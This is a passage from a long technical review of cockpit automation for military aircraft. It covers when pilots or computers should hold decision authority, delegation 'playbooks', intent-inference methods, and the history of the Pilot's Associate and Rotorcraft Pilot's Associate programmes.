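Inagaki uses an engine failure during take-off to argue that the machine should sometimes hold final authority. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, the take-off decision speed, the pilot should stop. If it fails at or above V1, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing.

The rule is simple, but near V1 the pilot has only one or two seconds to apply it. In that time the pilot must notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop and, if so, begin closing the throttles. An aircraft at 140 knots covers about 72 metres of runway every second.

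Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. A sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may resemble an engine failure. The pilot can also hesitate over whether to believe the alert. Wrong and late decisions both lead to losses that depend on the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected loss when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does.

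The better arrangement depended on speed. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Almost at V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation. This makes sense because a pilot with time to think may recognise a false alert, but hesitating at the last moment may lose the chance to stop safely.

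In an experiment by Inagaki and his colleagues, improving the pilot's display did not by itself make decisions as accurate as they were when authority could pass between pilot and computer. An "engine failure" message means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after, so the pilot has to interpret the message under extreme time pressure. Inagaki's earlier model had shown that a pilot who is to keep authority throughout needs a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" directly.

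He found a similar advantage for machine initiative in a simulated nuclear emergency. He and his colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 on the ten-level scale for a procedure for handling a ruptured steam-generator tube. At level 5 the machine waits for the operator's approval, at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects in time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the operator. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the best result for workload.

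Some combat aircraft already have automatic ground-collision avoidance, which works at level 6. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control unless the pilot pulls up hard enough.

Inagaki recognises the risks of giving machines this authority. The crew has to do extra monitoring because the computer can make mistakes, and a complicated rule for shifting tasks can surprise them. The pilot may believe that one condition has been met when the software has detected a slightly different one, and then not understand why the aircraft behaved as it did.

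### The objection from responsibility

A more fundamental objection is that the computer can have authority over a decision while the pilot remains responsible for it, a mismatch Feigh and Pritchett warn against. If a computer abandons a take-off because of a false alert and the aircraft runs off the runway, the captain may be legally responsible for the computer's decision and, in a military crew, may also have to answer for it to the chain of command. Billings's rule that pilots must be in command would forbid this arrangement.

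Inagaki calls the principle of human authority reasonable but rejects the assumption that it must always hold. He wants designers to settle the question with models, simulations and experiments instead of qualitative argument. His argument is a good reply to the claim that human authority is always safer. It leaves open who is accountable when the machine is wrong, because a model can include the harm an accident causes without determining who should answer for it.

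One partial solution is for a responsible person to authorise the machine's actions beforehand. Parasuraman and colleagues describe how the commander of a ship with the Aegis combat system sets rules for the current situation. In one mode the system prepares a weapon when a specified event occurs, but an operator has to press the fire button. In another it defends the ship without waiting for an operator, who may not have time to act. The designers keep the rule set small so that the person planning the defence can understand its consequences. The commander can then answer for the rules, though Parasuraman and colleagues warn that even a small set might interact in unforeseen ways.

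For aircraft, they preferred to keep the pilot in charge and recommended making every effort to get the pilot's consent before the automation acts, with rare exceptions for immediate threats to life. A system that always waits for consent is adaptable under the definitions used here, so the Navy's case for adaptive automation led to a design in which the machine would seldom reallocate tasks by itself. Asking for consent also takes attention, which Rouse thought an overloaded pilot lacked, so it helps only if answering the request takes the pilot less effort than doing the task.

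## The case for letting the crew decide what to hand over

Advocates of adaptable automation want the crew to start every transfer of tasks, and they try to make this quick enough for even a busy copilot. The commander is responsible for the helicopter, so they think the commander should decide when the machine takes over the sensor scan and when the crew takes it back. This keeps authority and responsibility with the same person, as Billings wanted.

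The crew also has information that the sensors don't pick up. A copilot may have heard on the radio that a friendly patrol has moved into the next valley, or that headquarters now wants a bridge left standing. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) give similar reasons for always letting people override combat systems: the commander's goals may change, the system may fire on friendly troops, and events may occur that the automation cannot handle.

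Advocates also expect crews to find such a system more predictable, because a copilot who orders the automatic scan knows that the system is doing it. Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that users might be unable to predict what a truly adaptive system would do. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo share the concern, although they note that several simulation studies did not find the expected harm to situation awareness. They add that people who value their skill at manual control may refuse to let a computer decide when to use automation.

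### Delegation and the playbook

The best-developed version of adaptable automation lets a person instruct the machine the way a supervisor instructs staff. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that the person and the machine need a shared model of the work, in which each large task divides into smaller ones. The person can then delegate a whole task or only a small part of it. They call their design a playbook, after the set moves a sports team learns so that players already know most of what to do when the coach calls a play by name.

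Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five kinds of instruction. In the attack helicopter they might sound like this:

- A goal: "Find out what is at the crossroads." The machine may use any available means, and must report if it cannot succeed.
- A plan: "Fly a reconnaissance of the crossroads." The machine follows the plan whatever the outcome, so it has done what the crew ordered even if fog hides the crossroads.
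- Something to avoid: "Stay out of the eastern valley."
- Something to include: "Look from the north ridge."
- A policy: "Staying hidden matters more than reporting quickly." The machine uses this to choose between courses of action that nobody has discussed.

An early prototype let an operator on the ground plan missions for a team of unmanned combat aircraft. The operator chose a type of mission, such as an attack on an airfield, and marked a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator could then press a "Finish Plan" button to have the software complete the plan, or specify more details, such as the formation and individual waypoints. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. If the orders were impossible, for example because the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reported the problem.

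### One call at three depths

Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, works through an order to fly an aircraft over a target and photograph it. A helicopter crew could use the same method. Suppose the crew and the software share a play called "recon" with four steps: fly to an observation point, scan the area, draft a spot report and fly to a rendezvous point. At 14:00 the copilot wants to know what is at a crossroads.

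| Depth of instruction | What the copilot orders | What the machine works out |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | "Recon the crossroads" | The observation point, route, height, speed, sensor, length of the scan and way out |
| Name and constraints | "Recon the crossroads from the north ridge, stay out of the eastern valley, finish the scan by 14:20" | The exact spot on the ridge, the route, height, speed, sensor and way out |
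| Step by step | Three waypoints at 50 feet and 65 knots, a hover behind the ridge, two minutes with the infrared camera, and two more waypoints for the way out | The control movements, the sweep of the camera and the wording of the draft report |

The constraints in the second call may conflict. Suppose the helicopter covers two kilometres a minute and the scan takes two minutes. The route through the valley is 24 kilometres long, so the scan would end at 14:14. The route around it is 40 kilometres, so the scan would end at 14:22, two minutes late. The software should report the conflict and let the copilot choose between entering the valley and extending the deadline. The copilot can choose better than the software because the copilot knows why the valley was off limits.

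The depth of a call determines how much the machine decides, but not whether it needs permission to act. Miller treats permission as a separate setting, with seven values that mostly condense the ten-level scale. "Approval" corresponds to level 5 and "override" to level 6. Another value, "monitor", has no counterpart on the scale. Under it, the supervisor plans and acts while the machine offers criticism.

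Each step of a play can have its own setting. The copilot might let the machine fly to the ridge under "override" but require approval for the spot report. Standing rules can also limit the machine's authority, for example by requiring a person to approve every weapon release. The crew can limit the machine's use of equipment too, letting it use the helicopter's own sensors freely but requiring approval before it redirects one of the battalion's drones.

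### Workload, unpredictability and competence

The shortest of the three calls takes a few seconds, but the copilot does not know which way the helicopter will turn. The longest makes surprises unlikely but takes much more work. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo credit Miller and Parasuraman with describing this trade-off. Automation is more predictable when the user starts it than when the system does, but the user has more to do.

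The trade-off also involves competence, meaning how well the crew and the machine together can handle the situations they meet. A play that always used the same route and height would be easy to call and predict, but it would serve the crew badly when an unexpected threat appeared. Handling more situations requires more decisions. If the crew makes them, its workload rises, and if the machine makes them, its behaviour becomes harder to predict. Good design can lessen these problems. For instance, a map of the planned route lets the copilot see the next turn at a glance.

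This weakens the claim that crews can predict a system that changes only on order. The copilot knows when the machine will start, but after giving a short order may know little about how it will proceed. A commander who says only "recon the crossroads" is also still responsible for the route, even though the software chose it. The commander was free to specify the route but may not have had time.

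Asking the copilot to approve the finished plan helps only if the copilot studies it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose friendly units to engage enemy targets in a simulated battle. Software that ranked the options or recommended one made their choices more accurate when its advice was right. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell more with software that was right 80% of the time than with software that was right 60% of the time. Software that supplied only facts, such as distances, did not cause this drop. A copilot who has received many good plans might therefore approve a bad one without checking it properly.

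### Evidence from unmanned vehicles

Most of the early work on playbooks took place outside the cockpit. Miller lists prototypes for unmanned combat aircraft, ground robots, mixed teams of unmanned vehicles and a game called RoboFlag. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) used the game in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*. One person supervised up to eight simulated robots trying to capture an opponent's flag, and could call plays, steer the robots by waypoints, or do both. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo count this as preliminary evidence that delegation improves performance, but want to know whether the benefit would hold under high workload and stress.

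In a 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, Gloria Calhoun argued that the crew should order changes in automation. Calhoun's earlier work on unmanned vehicles includes *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), written with Miller, Draper and colleagues.

Results from studies of drone operators may not apply to pilots. Someone supervising eight vehicles cannot steer them all by hand and has to give broad orders, whereas a helicopter pilot has one aircraft and can always take the controls. The pilot is also on board, so a poor plan may be fatal before anyone can correct it. The results probably apply better to a copilot who manages sensors and messages, because that job is closer to the drone operator's.

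### The RASCAL flights

The US Army has tested crew-selected automation in a modified Black Hawk helicopter called the RASCAL JUH-60A. Its computers could fly the aircraft through electronic controls, with the standard mechanical and hydraulic controls as a backup. *Army Black Hawk flies autonomously over California* (Brokke, 2012) describes a November 2012 flight over rugged country near San Jose. With test pilots aboard, the software flew 23 miles at an average of 40 knots, 200 to 400 feet above the ground, without prior knowledge of the terrain. It then found a safe landing spot in a forest clearing and hovered 60 feet above it, accurate to within a foot.

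That flight tested whether the machine could do the flying. Whalley, Goerzen and colleagues (2016), in *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System*, then tested software that could steer around obstacles, avoid threats and offer the pilot a choice of landing points. The pilot could select the system and, at any time, redirect it, share control with it or return to manual flight. New map symbols and modified flight displays showed the automation's current and planned actions.

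The pilots flew in simulated poor visibility over urban areas with air traffic restrictions, and at low level through mountains where threats appeared without warning. They used three versions of the cockpit. One had no autonomous features, one displayed the software's guidance for the pilot to follow by hand, and one had the full system. The display-only version served as a control, letting the team separate the value of the machine's route from the value of having the machine fly it. However, none of the versions let the machine start a handover, so the flights could not show whether the crew or the machine should do so, a question that requires a direct experimental comparison.

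The Army calls this approach Mission Adaptive Autonomy, although under the definitions used here it is adaptable rather than adaptive. Carl Ott, an Army test pilot on the 2012 flight, told DARPA (2018), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that the approach lets the pilot concentrate on commanding the mission while the aircraft flies itself and avoids obstacles. The pilot can still change the route or the plan in flight.

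### Giving orders is work

The main objection to crew control is Rouse's point that an overloaded pilot has little attention left for giving orders. Airline pilots already face this problem. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give the example of a late runway change, which forces the pilots to reprogram the flight management computer in the last minutes before landing.

Some invented figures illustrate why the timing matters. Suppose that doing the reconnaissance by hand takes 24 seconds of the copilot's attention a minute for ten minutes. A step-by-step order takes 50 seconds to give and 4 seconds a minute to check. The short call takes 3 seconds to give but 8 seconds a minute to check, because the copilot knows less about the plan.

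| Method | Attention over ten minutes | Attention in the first minute | First minute with 40 seconds of other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 240 seconds | 24 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Step-by-step order | 90 seconds | 54 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Short call | 83 seconds | 11 seconds | 51 seconds |

Both orders save more than 60% of the work overall, but the detailed order makes the first minute worse than it would be if the crew did the job by hand, and only the short call fits into that minute.

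One option is for the crew to decide before take-off what to hand over. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend software that lets operators specify, before a mission, the conditions under which automation should take a task, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did. British researchers developed their own scheme of pilot authorisation. The crew can also set priorities in advance by giving the machine a policy. In the version Miller describes, each rule that applies to a course of action adds or subtracts points, and the machine compares the totals. Miller and colleagues developed such a system to allocate battlefield communications capacity according to a commander's priorities.

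A policy for the spot report might give 5 points for reaching headquarters within a minute, subtract 4 for an unconfirmed identification and subtract 3 for interrupting the copilot during an attack. Sending the report at once scores 5 − 4 = 1. Asking the copilot to confirm it first scores 5 − 3 = 2 if the copilot answers quickly, and holding the report until after the attack scores 0, so the machine asks. If the crew had subtracted 6 points for an interruption, asking would score −1 and the machine would send the report unchecked. A crew choosing these numbers on the ground could easily miss this.

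The case for crew control also applies only in part when the crew authorises changes in advance, because the machine decides when the conditions are met, possibly on the basis of a sensor error. Like the earlier Navy report, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would still let the machine make certain safety responses without crew approval. An unconscious pilot is the clearest case for such an exception. The U.S. Army's *Army successfully tests in-flight life-saving system for incapacitated pilots* describes a later flight experiment that connected Mission Adaptive Autonomy to a monitor of the pilot's vital signs.

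The other reply is to make plays short enough to call in one phrase. This works best for situations the crew and designers have prepared for. If no play fits, the copilot has to build a plan step by step or do the job by hand. Even a familiar play has to fit the current situation. In Miller's example, an operator orders a new mission for an aircraft that is already airborne, so the software should drop the take-off step without being told. A shorter call leaves the software more to work out about the situation and what the crew wants.

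## Can a machine infer what the crew is trying to do?

A copilot can state the plan directly, for example by ordering the system to "recon the crossroads." For much of a flight, though, nobody gives such an order, and the software has to infer the plan from the crew's actions and the situation. Researchers call this intent inference, or plan recognition.

Software that misjudges the crew's plan can show the wrong page or take over the wrong task. When the software in Miller's helicopter inferred that the crew had met an unexpected enemy, it generally replaced route symbols on the map with threat symbols. That suits a crew under fire, but a crew only weaving through a narrow valley still needs the route. If the software also reassigned tasks, it might take over the sensors while the copilot was using them to look for power lines.

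Asking the crew what they are trying to do takes up their attention. The US Air Force's Pilot's Associate, an advisory system for fighter pilots, was meant to make recommendations without stopping to question the pilot during air-to-air combat, according to *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990).

### Scripts, plans and goals

The Pilot's Associate used a method that Norman Geddes outlined in a 1985 conference paper and developed in a 1989 doctoral thesis. Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999), in *GT-CATS*, describe how it works. The software holds three kinds of knowledge about the crew's job:

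- A goal is something the crew wants to achieve, such as surviving or finding the enemy.
- A plan is a way of achieving a goal. Hiding behind terrain and firing back are both plans for surviving.
- A script is a loosely ordered series of actions that carries out a plan. The script for a spot report might be to open the message page, enter the position and time, describe the vehicles and send.

A plan-goal graph is a diagram that connects the crew's goals to their actions. Each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into smaller goals, down to individual switch and control movements. Conditions on the links determine whether a plan is feasible. For example, the crew can hide behind a ridge only if one is within reach. When a plan could serve several goals, other conditions determine which one it probably serves. Some plans exclude each other, such as landing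 and continuing the route.

When the crew acts, the software first checks whether the action belongs to a script already under way. If not, it checks whether the action supports an active plan. If that fails too, it searches the graph for any other plan or goal the action could support in the current situation. If it finds none, it treats the action as a possible error. Each outcome can be shown with an invented example in which the helicopter is approaching its observation area and the copilot reports a parked truck.

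| What the crew does | Where the software finds a match | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The copilot enters the truck's position | The active script for the spot report | The copilot is still writing the report |
| The pilot descends below a ridge line | The active plan to approach unseen | The approach continues |
| The pilot turns hard and the copilot swings the gun to the left | An inactive plan to evade an attack | The crew has started a new plan |
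| The copilot shuts off fuel to a healthy engine | Nowhere | This may be an error |

The software first checks whether the crew's actions fit the plan it has already inferred. This keeps one stray action from changing the inferred plan, but it can also delay recognition that the crew has changed its mind. If a pilot descended below the ridge because of a warning light, the software would still interpret the descent as an attempt to approach unseen.

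A pilot's action that the software can't explain isn't necessarily a mistake. McCoy and Boys, who worked on the pilot's interface for the same Air Force programme, consider several possible causes in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. The software may have inferred the wrong plan, or the pilot may have started a second procedure alongside the first. The pilot may also have skipped a step, done the wrong thing or missed something important in the situation. Each case calls for a different response. If the software inferred the wrong plan, it should correct that inference, but if the pilot forgot a step, it should point out the step or perform it.

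McCoy and Boys describe intent inference as running a model of human performance backwards. Designers normally use such a model to work from a situation to the demands it creates, then to a plan and finally to the pilot's actions. Intent inference starts with the actions and works back to the situation that would explain them. The software can then compare that situation with the one indicated by sensor data.

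### How evasive flying could reveal gunfire

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate used this kind of backward reasoning to detect threats that its sensors could miss. Its task network held every task the crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of doing each one. Before take-off, the team built a version of the network for that mission. Each task had activation conditions, which marked it as started, and completion conditions, which marked it as finished. A condition could be a pilot's action or a fact about the aircraft or the battlefield. The software used these conditions to keep a current list of active, expected and completed tasks.

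"Actions on contact", the set of tasks that follows an unexpected meeting with the enemy, normally became active when the sensors detected an unplanned threat. The sensors did not detect small-arms fire, so the task network would still show a routine flight towards the target area while the crew was evading the fire.

A component called the crew intent estimator filled this gap by comparing the crew's behaviour with stored templates, which are patterns of actions typical of a task. A sharp turn alone might mean many things, but evasive manoeuvring together with weapon movements and radio calls resembled actions on contact. The estimator could then revise the task network to show that the crew was responding to a threat, and the displays would change accordingly.

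Eight pilots flew with the estimator in Boeing's simulator in early 1998 and rated it on questionnaires from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). They gave it 4.15, slightly above "frequently", for activating actions on contact when their intent or the situation made that appropriate. Unwanted activation when they meant to continue past a threat scored 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". The estimator also had trouble distinguishing actions on contact from a deliberate attack, in which crews use many of the same controls, and the developers set out to improve this before the flight demonstration.

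The ratings are encouraging but provide limited evidence about intent inference in general. The developers had implemented the estimator only for actions on contact, so it never had to choose among dozens of possible plans. The ratings also reflect what pilots remembered, not a count of correct and incorrect inferences. The simulator lacked the software for reallocating tasks, so a wrong inference could rearrange a pilot's displays but could not take a task away. Pilots might be less forgiving of wrong inferences that took tasks away from them.

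### Why rare plans cause false reports

Software that reliably recognises a crew's plan can still be wrong in most of its reports. Suppose a plan is in force in 100 of 1,000 checks. The software correctly reports it in 90 of those 100, but also falsely reports it in 180 (20%) of the other 900. Of its 270 reports, 180 are wrong, or two in three.

The next table varies these invented figures.

| Plan in force | Recognised when in force | Reported when not in force | Reports that are wrong |
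|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 64% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Recognizing a task every time the crew performs it would barely reduce errors, because nearly all of them are false reports made during the long periods when the crew is doing something else. Reducing those false reports helps much more. This matters for emergencies, when crews most want help, because they are also the rarest parts of most missions.

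Waiting for more evidence is one way to cut false reports. In the first row of the table, one sign of the plan raises its probability from 10% to 33%. A second sign of equal strength would raise it to 69%, and a third to 91%. This calculation assumes the signs are independent, which they often aren't. A pilot who turns hard to avoid a cliff may also slow down and call the wingman, and all three actions have the same innocent cause. Waiting for a third sign also uses up some of the time in which help would be useful.

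How certain the software needs to be before it acts depends on the action. Suppose an unnecessary page change delays the copilot by 2 seconds, and failing to make a necessary one delays the copilot by 6. If there is a 33% chance that the copilot needs the new page, changing it causes an expected delay of about 1.3 seconds and leaving it alone causes 2, so the software should change it. Now suppose that taking over the sensors by mistake causes a delay of 20 seconds, and failing to take them over when the copilot needs help causes a delay of 10. If the chance that the copilot needs help is also 33%, taking over causes an expected delay of about 13 seconds and waiting causes about 3, so the software should leave the sensors with the copilot.

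### Tests with operators and airline pilots

Outside military aviation, researchers have published more detailed tests. Callantine and colleagues noted that much of the data on comparable systems was classified or proprietary. Their program tracked how airline pilots used the autopilot modes of a simulated Boeing 757/767. It predicted which mode a pilot would use next, then checked the pilot's actions against the prediction. If an action didn't fit, the program looked for another valid mode that would achieve the same result. It could also flag late or missing actions.

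The program correctly predicted the mode behind 51% of the pilots' actions and explained another 28% as steps in a valid alternative, for a total of 79%. Callantine and colleagues calculated that minor improvements would raise this to 94%, but they identified those improvements from the same flights, so the figure might be lower for new ones. The conditions were also favourable. An airliner's flight management computer contains the intended route, and air traffic control issues explicit instructions, whereas a scout helicopter's crew may have to abandon their route without telling anyone why.

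Another difficulty in the flights was that pilots chose lower levels of automation as they became busier, to reduce mental effort. The same pilot with the same goal may therefore act differently under pressure, and software that has learned only how the pilot acts when less busy could mistake the change for a new plan.

An explanation that fits an action isn't always the pilot's own reason for it. *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) reports a more direct check on an earlier program, OFMspert, which followed people controlling NASA satellite equipment. In an experiment, its interpretations were comparable to those of a human expert and of the operators themselves. But the program did not model browsing, in which operators look through displays without a specific task. It could misinterpret the actions of a copilot who flips through map pages to get a general sense of the area.

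OFMspert did less well when the Georgia Tech researchers applied it to a Boeing 727, which has a conventional cockpit. According to Callantine and colleagues, the program represented work as a series of distinct steps and could not adequately describe navigating such an aircraft, which is mostly continuous. Much of a helicopter pilot's work is also continuous, so intent inference may work better for the copilot, whose page selections and messages are easier to separate into steps.

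### Probabilistic and learned methods

Geddes's method needs designers to write down the crew's possible plans beforehand. A newer approach, plan recognition as planning, needs only a description of the available actions, their effects and the goals a crew might have, so it can consider a route that no designer thought of. For each possible goal, the software works out what a sensible crew would do, then compares this with what the crew is doing. If a turn adds one minute to the quickest route to the observation point but five minutes to the quickest route home, the crew is probably heading for the observation point.

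*Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* proposes a system that infers the goals and plans of helicopter crews who also direct unmanned aircraft. Its designers point out that an assistant tied to a predefined plan may stop being useful once the situation changes. They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a sequence of actions when the true situation is uncertain. The model fits the problem well, but the system was still a concept, and experiments with pilots had yet to be done. The method also assumes that crews choose sensible actions, so it may have the most trouble inferring what a confused pilot intends.

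Machine learning can replace some of the hand-written knowledge with patterns from recorded flights, but an air force may have thousands of hours of routine transit and very few recordings of crews under fire. *Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites scarce data and strict safety requirements as reasons for a different approach, in which the model compares a pilot's sequence of operations with standard sequences.

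A simple version of such a comparison counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose a pilot selects a weapon, points the sensor and fires. A standard attack that also includes a laser range measurement differs by one change. A standard training run that ends with a simulated shot and a saved recording differs by two, so the attack is the closer match. The comparison needs little data and produces a record that an investigator can check. Its main limitation is the same as that of scripts, because it works only if the pilot roughly follows a standard procedure.

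*From Behavior to Natural Language* presents a neural network that converts a long record of an unmanned aircraft's behaviour into a written statement of its intent. A sentence such as "searching the north side of the valley" could be easier for a crew to check than a code or a probability. But the network interprets a drone's movements, not the actions of people in a cockpit, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for a crew. A language model could also draw on what the crew members say to each other. "We're taking fire from the left" is much stronger evidence than a sharp turn, provided the software can recognise the words over the noise and distinguish them from a repeat of another crew's radio call. Researchers in Munich have used the pilots' gaze as evidence instead.

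### Improvisation and deception

All these methods assume that people's actions follow from plans that software can identify. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman questioned that assumption in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), published the same year as Geddes's method. She contrasts the view that plans prescribe what people do with the view that people act according to the circumstances they meet. For example, a crew may intend to observe the crossroads from the north ridge, find dust blowing across it, try a line of trees instead and decide what to do next only after looking around. During those minutes, the crew may have no complete plan for the software to identify.

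*Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) observes that designers typically make a second assumption, that everyone's planning knowledge is valid and complete, so one library of plans can serve both the person and the machine. Such a library does not cover a crew that invents a tactic or acts on a false belief, for example that friendly troops hold a village when the enemy has taken it.

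Miller argues that military flying is unusually well suited to plan recognition because armies work out procedures in detail and train crews to fall back on them under pressure. This argument is good for common tasks such as reporting or responding to contact, but weaker for the tactical choices between them. Miller also describes the attack and scout mission as one of the most flexible in the military. The pilots' complaint about unwanted activation fits this pattern, because continuing past a threat is a legitimate choice that the software cannot easily distinguish from failing to notice the threat.

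Deception can make a crew's intentions harder to infer. A crew has no reason to hide its plan from its own software, but it may want to mislead the enemy. If the pilot feints towards one valley and then turns into another, the software may prepare the displays and route for the wrong one. An enemy could also use a decoy transmitter to trigger actions on contact and clutter the crew's map with false threats. Inferring the enemy's intentions, the subject of *Intelligent recognition method of target tactical behavior intention in air combat*, is harder still because opponents have every reason to mislead. Good results on either problem would not automatically carry over to the other.

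### Letting the crew correct the machine

Wrong inferences do less harm if the crew can see and change them. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel, which showed in a few words what the software took to be the current mission phase, the pilot's most important task, the copilot's most important task and its own. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and select another task. The feature was new to associate systems. Pilots rated the four items between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, where 4 meant "of considerable use", although some complained of too little training with the feature.

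Miller suggests that this display and the predictability of the software may have made pilots more willing to tolerate its occasional mistakes. This is plausible, but the simulator trials did not compare crews with and without the display. The display also improves crew coordination, even when the software's inferences are imperfect, because each pilot can see what the software has inferred the other is doing.

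Correcting the software adds work at a bad time. If two reports in three are wrong, a crew that checks them all will spend more effort correcting the software than confirming it. A busy pilot may not look at the buttons. The software then needs a rule for whether to treat silence as agreement, the same problem raised by a time-limited veto at level 6 of the automation scale. A safer rule would let an uncorrected inference change a display but require a clear sign of approval before the software reassigned a task.

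Crews can also state their intentions so that the software doesn't have to guess. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes an assistant that exchanges "intentions" with airline crews while they plan a diversion around bad weather. The pilots can tell the assistant what matters to them, and it can explain what its suggestions are meant to achieve. This suits decisions that allow a few minutes of discussion. A helicopter crew that comes under fire may have time only to turn away, and the software must then try to infer their intentions from the turn.

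## What Pilot's Associate and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate showed

Two American programmes combined intent inference with planning, sensor fusion and display control in a complete cockpit assistant. The Air Force's Pilot's Associate was for single-seat fighters, and the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was for attack helicopters with a crew of two. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) describes them as the two largest efforts in a field that had by then cost at least $240 million across more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries.

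### An electronic crew member for a fighter

Pilot's Associate was part of the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA set up in the 1980s to extend its computing research and find military uses for it. According to a history by the Good Science Project, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted to show Congress specific machines that the research would make possible. The fighter assistant was one of three, along with a battle-management system and a driverless reconnaissance vehicle. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes the programme partly as a test bed for speech processing, knowledge-based software and parallel computing, so DARPA could learn from it even if no pilot ever flew with the result.

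Published start dates for Pilot's Associate differ by a year. Miller and Dorneich date the two main contracts to 1985, but also quote the programme's managers as saying that work began in February 1986. The Good Science Project describes preliminary studies followed by implementation from 1986, which may explain the difference. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) gives the programme's dates as 1986 to 1992.

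Two industrial teams worked in parallel. Lockheed led eight companies and university groups on an assistant for air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft, part of McDonnell Douglas, led a team of three companies on one for attacking ground targets. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell $8.8 million, and each company agreed to pay half the development costs, hoping for an advantage in the coming competition for the Advanced Tactical Fighter. Miller and Dorneich value each contract at about $40 million. With the companies' matching share added, the DARPA awards come to only $26.4 million and $17.6 million, so the higher figures may cover later phases.

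The assistant consisted of expert systems, programs that apply rules written down with the help of specialists. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, who helped to run the programme for the Air Force, describe five that worked together:

- A situation assessor worked out what was happening outside the aircraft.
- A system-status assessor did the same for the aircraft's own equipment.
- A tactics planner responded to immediate threats.
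- A mission planner dealt with the effect of events on the plan the pilot had been briefed on.
- A pilot-vehicle interface connected the pilot with the other four.

If a fuel valve stuck, for example, the status assessor would identify the fault, and the mission planner would work out whether the fighter could still reach its target and return. Meanwhile, the tactics planner might recommend a hard turn away from an enemy, which would burn fuel the mission planner was trying to save. The pilot sometimes received contradictory advice like this because each expert system pursued its own objective. Lockheed's team developed its plan-goal graph partly to solve this problem, so that all the programs would give advice that served the same inferred purpose.

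### What ran in real time

In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit. The software diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. However, it needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. At that rate, a warning that the pilot needed within 5 seconds would take 30 seconds.

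The developers did not regard this as a failure. Much of the software was not running on the fastest computers available, and they expected better hardware within a few years. The Air Force was pleased with the result and hoped to have a version that could help fly missions within three years. For a second demonstration, in November 1989, the developers rewrote some programs in faster languages, moved some to faster machines and gave the system less perfect sensor data. The Air Force then moved the project into further development to prepare the system for the time pressure and uncertainty of battle.

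By 1991 each team had demonstrated a full simulated mission, but Pilot's Associate never reached an operational cockpit. Speed was one obstacle. The Good Science Project reports that the software also could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the resulting aircraft positions, which a tactics planner needs to do in air combat.

Banks and Lizza concluded that the design had often needed technology that did not exist. They listed methods of reasoning under uncertainty, models of the pilot, development tools, and ways to verify that a knowledge-based system works as intended. The lack of verification methods is the testing problem that advocates of a fixed division raise, and faster computers do not solve it. In September 1994, pilots, cockpit designers and software specialists met in Cambridge. According to Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, the software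 designers said that many parts of an electronic crew member existed but that nobody had integrated them. Participants still questioned whether an integrated system could run in real time.

### Moving the idea to a two-seat helicopter

Merkel (1987), in *Rotorcraft Applications of DARPA's Pilot's Associate*, was already discussing how the fighter technology might apply to helicopters. A separate Boeing project tested a related idea for managing cockpit displays. Pohlmann and Payne (1988), in *Pilots's Associate Demonstration One*, describe four prototype expert systems linked to an engineering flight simulator. The main one managed the information in the crew station, using data from a situation assessor, a mission planner and an integration controller.

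The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate cost about $80 million and was the Army's largest research and development effort for much of the 1990s. Miller and Dorneich date the contract to 1995 and the end of the work to 1999. The end date fits the other evidence, but the start date looks too late. The contract number in Miller's paper on the programme contains "93", which in Pentagon numbering normally indicates the fiscal year of the award, and Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* refers to the contract's sixth and final year. A contract that ran from 1993 to 1999 would fit both.

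Before designing the helicopter's assistant, the developers studied how Apache crews worked. Unlike a fighter pilot flying alone, the two crew members had to coordinate with each other, and by one informal estimate this took nearly a third of their time. They told each other what they were doing, what they planned to do next and what they wanted the other to do.

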